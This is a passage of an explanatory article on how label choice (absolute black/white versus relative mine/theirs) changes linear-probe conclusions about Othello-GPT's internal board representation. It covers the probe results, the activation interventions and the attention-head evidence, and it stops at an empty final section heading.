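# How the choice of probe target, coordinate frame and encoding changes conclusions about internal representations in sequence models

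## Probes, Othello and the choices behind a probe's label

A probe is a small classifier (or a regressor, if the target is a number) trained to predict a chosen variable from a neural network's internal activity. The network doesn't change while the probe is trained. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the variable. They have drawn such conclusions about grammar, geography, truth and board games, mostly in sequence models, which take in a string of symbols and predict the next one.

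The conclusion drawn from a probe can depend on how the researcher labels the data. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a model that learned to produce legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, labelled the discs on the board black or white, and linear probes, the simplest kind, did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled the discs by whether they belonged to the current player or to the opponent, and linear probes on the same model were almost perfect. A low score may therefore only mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable, or chose the right one but labelled it in an awkward form. A high score can also mislead, if the probe has picked up something that only correlates with the labelled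 variable.

### From activations to a probe

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, takes a sequence of tokens as input. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and one move in the Othello work. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers the layers compute are called activations. In each layer, attention first adds information from earlier positions to each vector, so the vector at move 20 can include information about move 3. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the vector at each position separately.

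Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this design as a running sum. Each part adds its output to a vector that they call the residual stream, and there is one such vector per token position:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, the vector in the residual stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added. A layer can remove earlier information only by adding its negative. Probes usually take their input from this stream, and many are linear for two reasons. First, each layer reads the stream through a linear projection, which is a set of weighted sums of its numbers, so the next layer can easily use any variable that a weighted sum can recover. Second, rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from or write to it, would not change the model's behaviour.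 The individual numbers are not natural units, so researchers look for directions instead.

A linear probe is just such a set of weighted sums. For one Othello square with three possible labels, it computes

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

where x is the residual stream vector and W holds three weight vectors, one per label. The probe multiplies x by each of them to get three scores. The softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one, which turns them into probabilities, and the largest wins. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the geometric picture: a linear probe looks for a flat surface that separates the activations of one class from those of another, and the weight vector points straight out from that surface. Othello-GPT's stream has 512 numbers, so one square takes 512 × 3 = 1,536 weights. The whole board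 takes an array of 512 × 64 × 3, or 98,304 weights, with a separate softmax for each square.

The nonlinear probe in the Othello work puts a hidden layer in between:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

Here W₂ turns the 512 numbers into H hidden values, the ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, and W₁ turns the result into three scores. This lets the probe compute "exactly one of these two things is true" from two separate readings, which no single weighted sum can do. When a nonlinear probe succeeds, then, the probed network may have computed the variable itself, or it may have represented only the information needed, with the probe doing the last step.

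Once researchers have found a linear direction for a variable, they can also trace which components added that direction to the residual stream, as Nanda and colleagues did. The stream is the sum of the token vector and the output of each part of each layer, so a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates splits exactly into one contribution from each.

### What a high score shows

A high score from a linear probe is usually taken to show that the information is present at that point in the network and that it is in a form later layers can easily use. For Othello, the first is almost a given, because the input is the list of moves, which determines the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites the general result, the data-processing inequality, that no representation carries more information about a target than its input does. A probe on Othello-GPT can still show whether the network has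 turned the moves into a form from which a simple readout can recover the board.

A probe's score does not show by itself that the model uses the information. The probe may read a direction in the residual stream that no later layer uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the causal gap. To close it, researchers intervene on the activations to change the probe's reading, then check whether the model's output changes to match. In Othello, they edit the activation vector until the probe labels some square with a different disc, then check whether the model's next moves are legal on the edited board.

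Garg lists two more ways that probe results can be misleading. A powerful enough probe can learn the task itself. Probes are also often surprisingly accurate on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, because random arithmetic still preserves much of the input. Careful studies therefore also train a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Much of the interest in linear probes comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses and is probably false, since some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form covers only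 some features, which makes it very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed feature was not one of them. Lee and colleagues propose tying each claim to a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. The feature then counts as linearly represented if some linear readout predicts it with an average error below a tolerance fixed in advance. Whether the model uses the feature is a separate claim. Their definition of a feature includes the rule that assigns the labels, so "black, white or empty" and "mine, theirs or empty" are different features, and one can be linear even if the other is not.

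### Othello and Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken line, along a row, column or diagonal, between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player who cannot flip any discs forfeits the turn. The player with more discs at the end wins.

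In the usual starting position, with columns lettered a to h from the left and rows numbered from the top, White has discs on d4 and e5, and Black has discs on e4 and d5. Black opens on f5. The white disc on e5 is now between black discs on d5 and f5, so it turns black. White answers on f6, which traps e5 on the diagonal between d4 and f6 and turns it white. Black then plays e6, which traps e5 in the column between e4 and e6 and turns it black again.

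After the Othello moves f5, f6 and e6, the disc on e5 has changed colour three times, although e5 does not appear in the move list. If White had answered f5 with f4 instead of f6, e5 would have stayed black and e4 would have flipped. Beckmann and Queloz contrast this with chess, where the move history shows fairly directly that a black knight stands on d4. In Othello the only general way to find a disc's colour is to replay the game, because each flip depends on the colours around it and those depend on earlier flips. Li and colleagues therefore describe the board as a nonlinear function of the moves. They note that occupancy is easier. It is a linear function of the move list, since a square outside the central four is occupied exactly when it appears in the list.

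Li and colleagues built Othello-GPT, a small GPT-type transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four that are filled at the start. The tokens are bare index numbers, so nothing in the input indicates that c4 is next to b4, or that there is a board. The main version was trained only to predict the next move, on 20 million games of random legal moves. These games contain no strategy to imitate, so the best possible prediction spreads its probability over the legal moves. Which moves are legal depends on where each player's discs are, so the model might represent the board internally.

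On games it had not trained on, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memory does not explain this result. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves, which removes a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. A version trained on championship games, of which there were only about 140,000, did worse, at 5.17%. However, the top prediction can be legal even when the model gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up all the probability on illegal moves and found that it grows as the game goes on, to 7.1% by move 58.

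Othello is convenient for probing because a short program can compute the true board after every move, so labels are easy to generate and contain no mistakes. Researchers still have to choose what the labels should describe.

### Variable, frame and encoding

Writing a label involves three choices, and it is easy to make all of them at once without noticing.

One choice is the target variable, the quantity that the probe has to predict. In Othello it could be what stands on e5, whether the last move flipped e5, or whether e5 matters to any legal move. Most Othello probes target the contents of squares, but Nanda and colleagues also trained probes to detect flips. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on the legality of a move, with separate classes for moves onto an occupied square, moves that flip nothing, and moves that only the opponent could legally make. The probes distinguished these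 classes, and the directions for "legal" and "illegal" were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.83, where −1 would be exactly opposite. Outside board games, even naming the variable can be hard. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a probe trained on texts about politicians may detect politics, or people, unless the researcher chooses the contrasting examples carefully.

The frame is the point of view from which the researcher labels the variable. Absolute labels give each square as black, white or empty, whoever is to move. Relative labels give it as mine, theirs or empty, as seen by the player to move. (Some papers write "yours" or "opponent" for "theirs", and "current" for "mine".) The three moves above show how differently the two behave:

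| Position | To move | e5, absolute | e5, relative | d5, absolute | d5, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | white | theirs | black | mine |
| After f5 | White | black | theirs | black | theirs |
| After f6 | Black | white | theirs | black | mine |
| After e6 | White | black | theirs | black | theirs |

The relative label stays the same for the disc on e5, which flips on every move, but changes on every move for the disc on d5, which never flips. Converting between a disc's color and its relative label requires knowing only whose turn it is. If nobody forfeits a turn, the move number is enough to determine this, because Black makes the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones. A forfeit breaks this pattern, and the move list does not record it because the vocabulary has no token for a pass.

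The encoding is the form in which the researcher writes the variable down. The relative state of e5 could be one of three classes, two yes/no facts (is it occupied, and is it mine?), or a number such as −1 for theirs, 0 for empty and 1 for mine. These encodings hold the same information, since a fixed rule translates any of them into the others, but they constrain a linear probe differently. A probe for three classes has a separate weight vector for "empty", while a probe for a single number has only one direction, and empty squares have to land halfway along it between the two players' discs.

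Nanda and colleagues offer a thought experiment in which the choice of label determines whether a representation counts as linear. Suppose a model computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between them. A researcher whose labels are distances would call that representation nonlinear, but one whose labels are squared distances, the quantity used in Newton's law, would call it perfectly linear.

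## Othello-GPT probed for black and white discs

Li and colleagues built Othello-GPT to investigate a dispute about language models. Some researchers argued that a network trained only to predict the next word learns surface statistics, a long list of correlations in its training text. Others suspected that such networks also build some internal model of the process that produced the text. A chess study by Toshniwal and colleagues (2021) gave the second group some support, because a model trained on lists of chess moves seemed to keep track of the pieces. That study did not examine how the model stored this information, and Li and colleagues took up the question with Othello, a simpler game.

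### Probing every layer

*Emergent World Representations* labelled every square black, white or empty, and trained a separate three-way classifier for each of the 64 squares. Each classifier's input was the activation vector at the latest move, which the model also uses to predict the next move. The paper repeated this for the output of each of the eight layers, first with linear probes and then with probes that had one hidden layer. It trained the probes on four fifths of the activation-label pairs and measured errors on the rest. Because it split pairs and not whole games, positions from the same game could end up in both sets.

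They probed three networks: the main model, trained on random games; the model trained on championship games; and a copy with random weights. These are the percentages of squares that the probes got wrong:

| Layer | Linear, random weights | Linear, championship games | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, random weights | Nonlinear, championship games | Nonlinear, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
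| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, or about 13 per board, while the best nonlinear probe was wrong on 1.7%, or about one per board. The standard deviations were at most 0.1 percentage points, so noise cannot explain the gap.

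A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 52.95% of the time. (A footnote in the paper puts this error at 47%, but that appears to be the share of correct guesses, since slightly more than half of the squares are occupied on average over a game.) Even the linear probes on the random network did far better, with errors of 27% to 29%. Because random weights preserve some of the input, Li and colleagues treated the random network as the baseline.

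Against that baseline, the linear probes on the main model gained at most about 7 percentage points, which Li and colleagues called a marginal improvement. Nonlinear probes gained over 24 points at layer 7. On the random network, adding a hidden layer to the probe barely helped. This suggests that the nonlinear probe was not working out the board from the moves by itself, although the random weights may have scrambled the moves too badly for any probe to do so.

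The championship model fell in between, with a best nonlinear error of 9.4%. Its board was harder to decode than the other trained model's, and it also made more illegal moves. This fits the idea that the models use their internal representation of the board to choose moves, although two trained models are a small sample.

Li and colleagues also found that probes with more hidden units were more accurate. Probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not for very long. The researchers suggest that the model takes a while to register a change and later begins to lose that information.

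The probes' weights also had some structure. When Li and colleagues projected the weight vector of each square's classifier down to a few dimensions, neighbouring squares tended to land near each other. The points formed a recognisable grid for the trained models and a more jumbled one for the random network. The models were not given the board's layout, so the trained ones must have learned something of it from the moves.

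### Editing the board inside the model

An accurate probe might still be reading information that the model never uses. In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li illustrates how to test this with a story about a crow that overhears people calling out Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves too. One day the players find two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like their board. This suggests that the crow is tracking the game, but it might not be looking at the seeds, so a player rearranges them. The crow then calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

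For Othello-GPT, the equivalent of moving the seeds is to change the activations until the probe reports a different board. The procedure has these steps:

1. Run the model on a partial game and use the probe to read the current board, B.
2. Choose one square and change its state, which gives an edited board, B′.
3. At some starting layer, adjust the activation vector at the latest move until the probe reports B′.
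4. Pass the adjusted vector to the next layer, adjust that layer's output in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
5. Compare the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on B′.

The adjustment in step 3 uses gradient descent, the same method that trains the probe, but with the roles reversed. In training, the activations stay fixed while the probe's weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the activation vector x changes:

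x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the probe gives a high probability to the edited board. Its gradient with respect to x points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the procedure moves x a step of size α in the opposite direction.

Step 4 is necessary because attention keeps bringing in information from earlier moves, whose activations still reflect the original board. In one example, Li and colleagues edited a disc at layer 5, and the model had restored it by layer 6. After they also edited later layers, the model stopped restoring it. The starting layer also mattered, because the early layers do not yet represent the board reliably and an edit near the end leaves too few layers to compute the new legal moves.

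The opening from the previous section shows what a successful edit should do. After Black plays f5, White's only disc is on d4, and White can legally play d6, f4 or f6. Suppose a researcher edits the activations so that the probe's output for e5 changes from black to white. On that board, f6 is no longer legal, since it would trap nothing, but c5, e3 and g5 become legal, because each would trap a black disc against the new white one. The model should therefore drop f6, keep d6 and f4, and add the three new moves. If the edit had no effect, the model would make four errors, one for the illegal move it still predicts and three for the legal moves it misses.

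To count errors, Li and colleagues treated a square as a predicted move if the model gave it a probability above 1/(2N), where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. In the example N is 5, so the threshold is 10%, half of what each legal move would get if the model divided its probability evenly among them.

They ran 1,000 cases in which legal play could reach the edited board and 1,000 in which it could not. The e5 example belongs to the second group, because Black's f5 has to flip e5. In the final version of the paper, the model averaged 0.12 errors per case on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones with the edits, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without them. The first version of the paper also reported a large drop, from 2.23 to 0.22 on the reachable boards and from 1.76 to 0.18 on the unreachable ones.

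The unreachable boards are the harder test because no sequence of legal moves leads to them. If the model stored only a summary of the moves, which the probe translated into a board, an edit that produced a reachable board could work by swapping in another game's summary. There is no such game for an unreachable board, yet the model still predicted the right moves, which suggests that later layers work from something like the separate contents of the squares.

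Li and colleagues then used the edits to find which squares mattered for a given move. They changed the state of one square at a time and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the championship model, as one would expect of a model trained on games between players trying to win.

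### Why a nonlinear representation seemed likely

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board and that the representation is "nonlinear in an essential way". The first conclusion has held up well. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, splits it into two claims and considers the evidence for both strong. In his account, the probes mainly support the claim that the activations contain information about the board, and the interventions mainly support the claim that the model's behaviour depends on that information.

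The second half, about the form of the representation, was a reasonable reading of the results. Linear probes had failed at every layer of both trained models, while adding a single hidden layer to the probe brought the error below 2%. The interventions also supported this reading. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues tried to edit the represented board with the linear probes, and every attempt did worse than leaving the activations alone.

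In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda explains why he had doubted that the model represents the board nonlinearly. The model might store the board in a nonlinear form that its later layers can use, or it might store simpler features as directions, which the probe combines to get black and white. He favoured the second explanation, partly because the methods seemed too powerful to him, since gradient descent can push activations far from anything the model would normally produce. Even so, he counted the successful interventions as moderate evidence for a nonlinear representation. By Nanda's account, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original Othello-GPT paper, expected a truly nonlinear one.

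Neither the random-network comparison nor the interventions could distinguish between Nanda's two explanations. The comparison shows that the probe cannot compute the board from a random network's scrambled record of the moves, but the probe might still manage one short final step from features that a trained network has already computed. The interventions would succeed whether the model stored disc colours or only two simpler features from which the probe works them out. In the second case, gradient descent through the probe would change those features, and the model's predictions would change with them.

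In a lecture, Bau (2026), another of the paper's authors, makes the general point by analogy. If students use pocket calculators to solve a maths problem, their success does not show how much of the maths they know.

### The labels stayed the same

The experiments varied the type and size of the probe, the layer, the training games and the starting point of the interventions, but not the labels. Every probe classified squares as black, white or empty, and the interventions used the same three labels for the edited boards.

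Li and colleagues considered one other target, whether a square is occupied at all, but rejected it as too easy because occupancy is a linear function of the move list. Although they considered which variable to probe, they do not seem to have considered which frame to use, fixed colours or the player to move. This is understandable, since most people picture an Othello board in black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the model, by contrast, has to produce Black's moves and White's moves in turn. In his article for The Gradient, Li acknowledged that the team had assumed the form of the representation, 64 squares with three possible states each, and asked whether researchers could discover such a form instead. His description of the form does not specify what the three states are.

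The failure of the linear probes bothered the team. Bau recalls telling Li that the classifier really should be linear, and says Li tried very hard to make one work. They did not try training a probe on only some of the positions, such as those with the same player to move. Bau says he is embarrassed by this and now often recommends such subset analyses when results are noisy. In the slides for his course, Neural Mechanics' *Probing* (2026), the task is still to say whether square f5 is white, black or empty, and the students have to work out what went wrong.

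Each linear probe therefore had to use the same weights for Black's turns and White's turns. This is why the probes failed, and why Nanda and colleagues had much more success with relative labels. Even the linear probes' modest success with black and white was less than it seemed, because Garg later found that disc placement alone, without any flips, accounts for it.

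## The same model probed for the current player's discs

Nanda arrived at the relative labels by studying a single neuron in Othello-GPT. He looked at the model's components before training any probes. He mainly used activation patching, which involves running a model on two almost identical inputs, copying one activation from the first run into the second, and checking how much of the first run's output is restored.

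### A neuron that fired on alternate moves

Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second input by changing only the last move. The square he calls C0 was a legal next move after the original move but not after the new one. (He counts squares and layers from zero.) He then copied single neurons, the hidden values inside an MLP, from the original run into the changed one. A few of them mattered, and copying neuron 1393 in layer 5 alone restored 75% of the lost score for C0.

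To see what this neuron responded to, Nanda ran the model on 50 games and collected the 1% of positions in which it was most active. Some had a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2, and others had the reverse. Within a game, the neuron tended to fire on every other move. When Nanda swapped black and white on alternate moves, the two patterns became one, with the opponent's disc on D1 and the current player's on E2. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so if C0 is empty, the current player can trap the disc on D1 by placing one on C0. The neuron also raised the model's score for C0, as expected if it detects that this move is legal.

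Almost all of the neuron's high activations came from positions with this pattern, but its activation was negative in some positions that also had the pattern, so it must depend on something else too. Still, Nanda soon found other neurons that made sense only after the swap. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fitted a decision tree to every MLP neuron, and according to Cao and colleagues, the neurons it found for trapping discs are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

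Nanda first thought of the two sides as the "next" and "previous" player. Olah suggested "my" and "their", which became the usual terms.

### Separate probes for Black's and White's turns

Nanda guessed that linear probes had failed because they had to cover both players' turns at once. Relabelling the boards to test this seemed tedious to program, so he kept the labels black, white and empty, and trained one probe only on positions with Black to play and another only on positions with White to play. Within each set, the black/white and mine/theirs frames agree, since on Black's turns every black disc is "mine".

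He used four million random games and the residual stream after layer 6. He left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the model behaves oddly (the vector at the first move is about 20 times as long as the others). He acknowledges that this probably made his task somewhat easier than Li and colleagues' task.

Each probe was almost perfectly accurate on its own positions. When Nanda ran the Black-to-play probe on White's turns, he had to swap its outputs for black and white. It then worked fairly well, though it made more mistakes in the corners. If the model stored fixed colours, the swap should have been unnecessary, because the direction for a black disc would be the same whoever was to play. The weights also fit this result. For each square, Nanda subtracted each probe's weight vector for white from its vector for black, and the two probes' directions were nearly opposite.

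This settled the disagreement between Olah and Wattenberg in Olah's favour. Wattenberg later wrote the follow-up paper with Nanda and Andrew Lee. Nanda noticed afterwards that Haoxing Du had made the same observation about models that play Go.

### Relative labels on every move

For the paper, Nanda and colleagues replaced the pair of probes with a single linear probe for each layer, trained on all turns with the labels mine, theirs and empty. They probed the same model as Li and colleagues, using the released weights. They had 3.5 million games available for training, but the probes stopped improving after about 100,000 samples. They tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games.

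At least two other groups of probes allow the same comparison. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* used a newly trained model of the same size, and Garg went back to the original weights. These are the percentages of squares that each study's probes got right at the best layer:

| Study | Model | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/theirs/empty |
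|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | original | 79.6 | 98.3 | not tried |
| Nanda and colleagues | original | 75.0 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* | retrained | 75.8 | not tried | 99.5 |
| Garg | original | 74.5 | 89.2 | 98.6 |

With relative labels, the linear probe was slightly more accurate than the nonlinear probe had been with black/white labels. Its error rate was 0.4%, or about one wrong square in every four boards, compared with 16 wrong squares per board for the linear probe with black/white labels. Garg also trained nonlinear probes on the relative labels, and they were 98.5% accurate, so adding a hidden layer did not improve accuracy.

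Linear black/white probes on the same weights had an error of 20.4% in Li and colleagues' study and 25.0% in Nanda and colleagues' study. Nanda and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the two later studies also found errors near 25%. Garg trained probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the earlier work, and treats their scores as lower bounds. The gap of about five points between black/white results is small compared with the gap of 20 points or more between the two ways of labelling.

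Nanda and colleagues compared their probes with four baselines. Two were the linear and nonlinear black/white probes. The third, choosing the most common state for each square at each move, gives 61.8%. Even the linear black/white probe beat this, so it had picked up some information about the board. The fourth was a linear probe on a network with random weights, and its result is harder to explain. It scored between 34% and 37%, which is worse than the 47% a probe would get by always answering "empty", and far below the 71% to 73% that Li and colleagues got from a random network. The gain from switching from black/white to relative labels doesn't depend on this baseline, since both scores come from the trained model.

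Accuracy with relative labels also rises steadily through the model. In the retrained model, it rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.1% after the fifth, while the black/white probes stayed between 74.9% and 75.8% at every layer. A researcher who tried only black/white labels would have concluded that the later layers add nothing to the linear representation of the board.

In hindsight, the relative frame is natural for this model because the same rule applies to both players. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls it an egocentric view of the board. Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

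### Editing the board by adding a vector

A linear probe also makes interventions much simpler. Li and colleagues had needed several steps of gradient descent through a nonlinear probe to change one disc. Nanda and colleagues just added a vector to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αp

Here p is the probe's direction for one label on one square, such as "mine" on e5, and α sets the size of the push. They applied this push at each layer. To erase a disc, they pushed in the "empty" direction instead.

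The effect of the "mine" vector on a disc's colour depends on whose turn it is. After Black opens with f5, White is to move and the disc on e5 is black. Adding the "mine" vector for e5 should make the model treat that disc as white. On one of Black's turns, adding the same vector should make the model treat a white disc on e5 as black.

Nanda's first attempts, in the earlier write-up, were even simpler. He took the activation after layer 4, reversed its component along the mine-or-theirs direction for one square, and did not edit later layers. The first case worked. Others needed a larger change or an edit one layer earlier, and changing two discs at once had a weaker effect. Newly legal moves also tended to be less probable than moves that were legal both before and after the edit. In one example, a move's log probability rose from −11 to −4, or from about 0.002% to 2%, while ordinary legal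 moves were near −2, or 14%. Nanda considered these case studies the weakest part of his investigation.

The paper tested the method on 1,000 cases. For each one, Nanda and colleagues counted the legal moves on the edited board, N, and compared that set of moves with the model's N most probable moves. As before, illegal moves in the model's top N and legal moves missing from it both counted as errors. These are the average errors per case:

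| Edit | No intervention | Gradient descent with the nonlinear probe | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two sets are the same size, so each illegal move in the top N leaves out one legal move and counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means one illegal move in every 20 cases.

The difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is too small to show that vector addition is better than gradient descent at changing colours, and Nanda and colleagues claim only that it is equally effective. Equal performance is still striking, because adding a fixed vector works only if later layers respond to that particular direction, while gradient descent can find any change that satisfies the probe.

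As with the gradient method, the edit has to cover enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may still be using information about the old board from earlier layers, or that it may repair its computation after an edit, as other researchers have observed in language models.

### Empty squares and flipped discs

Only occupied squares have different labels in the two frames, since an empty square is empty for both players. Emptiness is also much easier to compute, because the model only has to check which moves have appeared.

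Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention does almost exactly this. A probe distinguishing empty from occupied squares was 76.8% accurate before the first attention step and 98.9% accurate right after it, before the first MLP. For each of the 60 playable squares, they also calculated from the weights what the first layer's attention heads (parallel units that copy information between positions) write into the residual stream when a player has moved there. The average cosine similarity between this output and the probe's "empty" direction was −0.862, so the "empty" direction is close to the reverse of "somebody has played here".

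Even a probe for whether a square is empty can mislead. In his earlier write-up, Nanda found layer 4 neurons that each seemed to compute whether a particular square was empty, and he nearly used them as a showcase. He then realised that the model should have worked out emptiness long before layer 4. The neurons' outputs were an even better match for the directions that raise a square's score as the next move, with cosine similarities of around 0.8 to 0.9. A square with a high score is almost certainly empty, and Nanda's probe, trained on a late layer, had probably picked up that correlation.

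Lee found that a linear probe could also detect whether the latest move flipped a given disc. Few discs flip on any one move, so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always predicting "not flipped". Nanda and colleagues therefore reported the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted flips that are real with the share of real flips that the probe detects. The F1 score rose from about 75% at the start of the model to 97% in the later layers.

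This target is also independent of the frame, but it determines the relative label of a flipped disc. A disc that has just flipped belongs to the player who just moved, so it is always "theirs" for the player to move. Without the flip, it would still be "mine". Nanda and colleagues used this to test whether the model uses the flip direction. They picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the direction for "flipped", expecting the model to play as if the disc had kept its old colour. The average error fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear effect but weaker than the one they got by editing the board directly.

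They had not expected the model to represent flips at all. A program could update the board by applying the flips after each move, but a transformer with eight layers can't repeat that step 60 times. According to Cao and colleagues, Lin and colleagues later found a neuron in an early MLP that fires after a move traps discs. The neuron updates the model's representation of the board to flip those discs, which suggests that flips are a step in computing the board.

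### Attention heads that follow one player

The attention heads provide evidence for the relative frame, and this evidence does not depend on the choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to every other move. After move 20, with Black to play, such a head might attend to Black's moves (1, 3, 5 and so on). After move 21, with White to play, it attends to White's even-numbered moves. The head therefore follows the player to move, since a head that followed a fixed colour would have kept attending to the odd-numbered moves. Other heads follow the opponent.

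Nanda had seen this pattern before he found neuron 1393, but he did not recognise what it meant. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* later measured how common it is. Counting layers from one, heads that follow one player's moves make up at least 87% of the heads in layers 3 to 6, but only 22% in layer 7 and 27% in layer 8. The paper suggests that the model has therefore largely finished computing the board state by the fifth layer. Consistent with this, its interventions worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, although probes were about as accurate there as anywhere in the model.

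### Legal moves before the board

If the model always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues applied the model's final output step to each layer to read out its move predictions early. They then compared the first layer at which the linear probe got all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the move predictions were all legal.

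In the first half of the game, the board usually came before the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves came before the complete board in some positions, and this became more common towards the end. Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is strict, since the model might not need every square. The pattern remained when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be correct, and when they required only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

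Late in the game, few empty squares are left and each is more likely to be a legal move, so the model might predict legal moves from facts simpler than the board state, such as whether an empty square has the opponent's discs around it. But the board state still matters in these positions. In 1,000 positions after move 30, vector edits reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for the same task, or that it makes a rough prediction in the early layers and uses the board state to refine it.

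The probes also become less accurate near the end of the game. The model may not compute the full board because a shortcut makes it unnecessary, or it may have learned the shortcut because the late board is too hard to compute. Nanda and colleagues could not tell which. A probe with the right frame can therefore be nearly perfect on average and still miss part of how the model selects moves.

### Smaller models and other tests

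*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* also trained models with as few as one layer and one attention head. The smallest still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. In the one-layer models, linear probes with relative labels were about as accurate as they are after the first layer of the full-sized model, where they classify roughly 90% of squares correctly.

The researchers then tested whether these models use the board. They took a position with two possible next moves, gave the model one of them, and edited the activations to match the board that the other would have produced. If the model uses the board, its predictions should then resemble those it makes after the other move. This worked in a model with four layers and one head, but not in the one-layer model. The researchers concluded that the one-layer model represents the board linearly without using it. The edit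 may have failed partly because only the final output step follows it in a one-layer model, leaving no further layer to work out new legal moves.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, retrained the eight-layer model and used separate linear probes for "own", "enemy" and "empty". Accuracy again rose through the layers, but they argue that linear probes mainly find whatever helps with classification and show little about what each layer contributes. They prefer sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. With these, they found features for the edges and corners of the board in the first layer and for the often-flipped central squares in later layers. However, they chose which features to examine by how well each predicted whether a square was empty, the player's or the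 opponent's, so the selection still depended on the researchers' choice of labels.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) is more critical of the earlier methods. It trains seven language models on Othello and replaces board probes with measures of how often the models predict illegal moves and how well their internal representations align. It uses these measures to test whether the models have learned the layout of the board up to isomorphism, meaning that the squares have the right relations to each other whatever form the model stores them in. It considers this more direct evidence that the models learn the board. The paper supports the broader claim about world models but does not replicate the mine/theirs result, because it does not compare labels for the discs.

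In a closer replication, Wong trained a small model on a 6×6 version of Othello. A linear probe was 99.1% accurate at telling "theirs" from "mine" on occupied squares, and another was 99.99% accurate at finding the empty ones. A probe for the board one move earlier did almost as well as the one for the current board. The two boards differ only by the last move and its flips, so the high score does not show that the model keeps a separate copy of the old board. A probe for whether the move number was odd or even was 100% accurate from just after the first attention step through layer 6. So the small model linearly represents both whose disc is on a square and whose turn it is, which together determine the disc's colour.

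## Why one labelling is linear and the other is not

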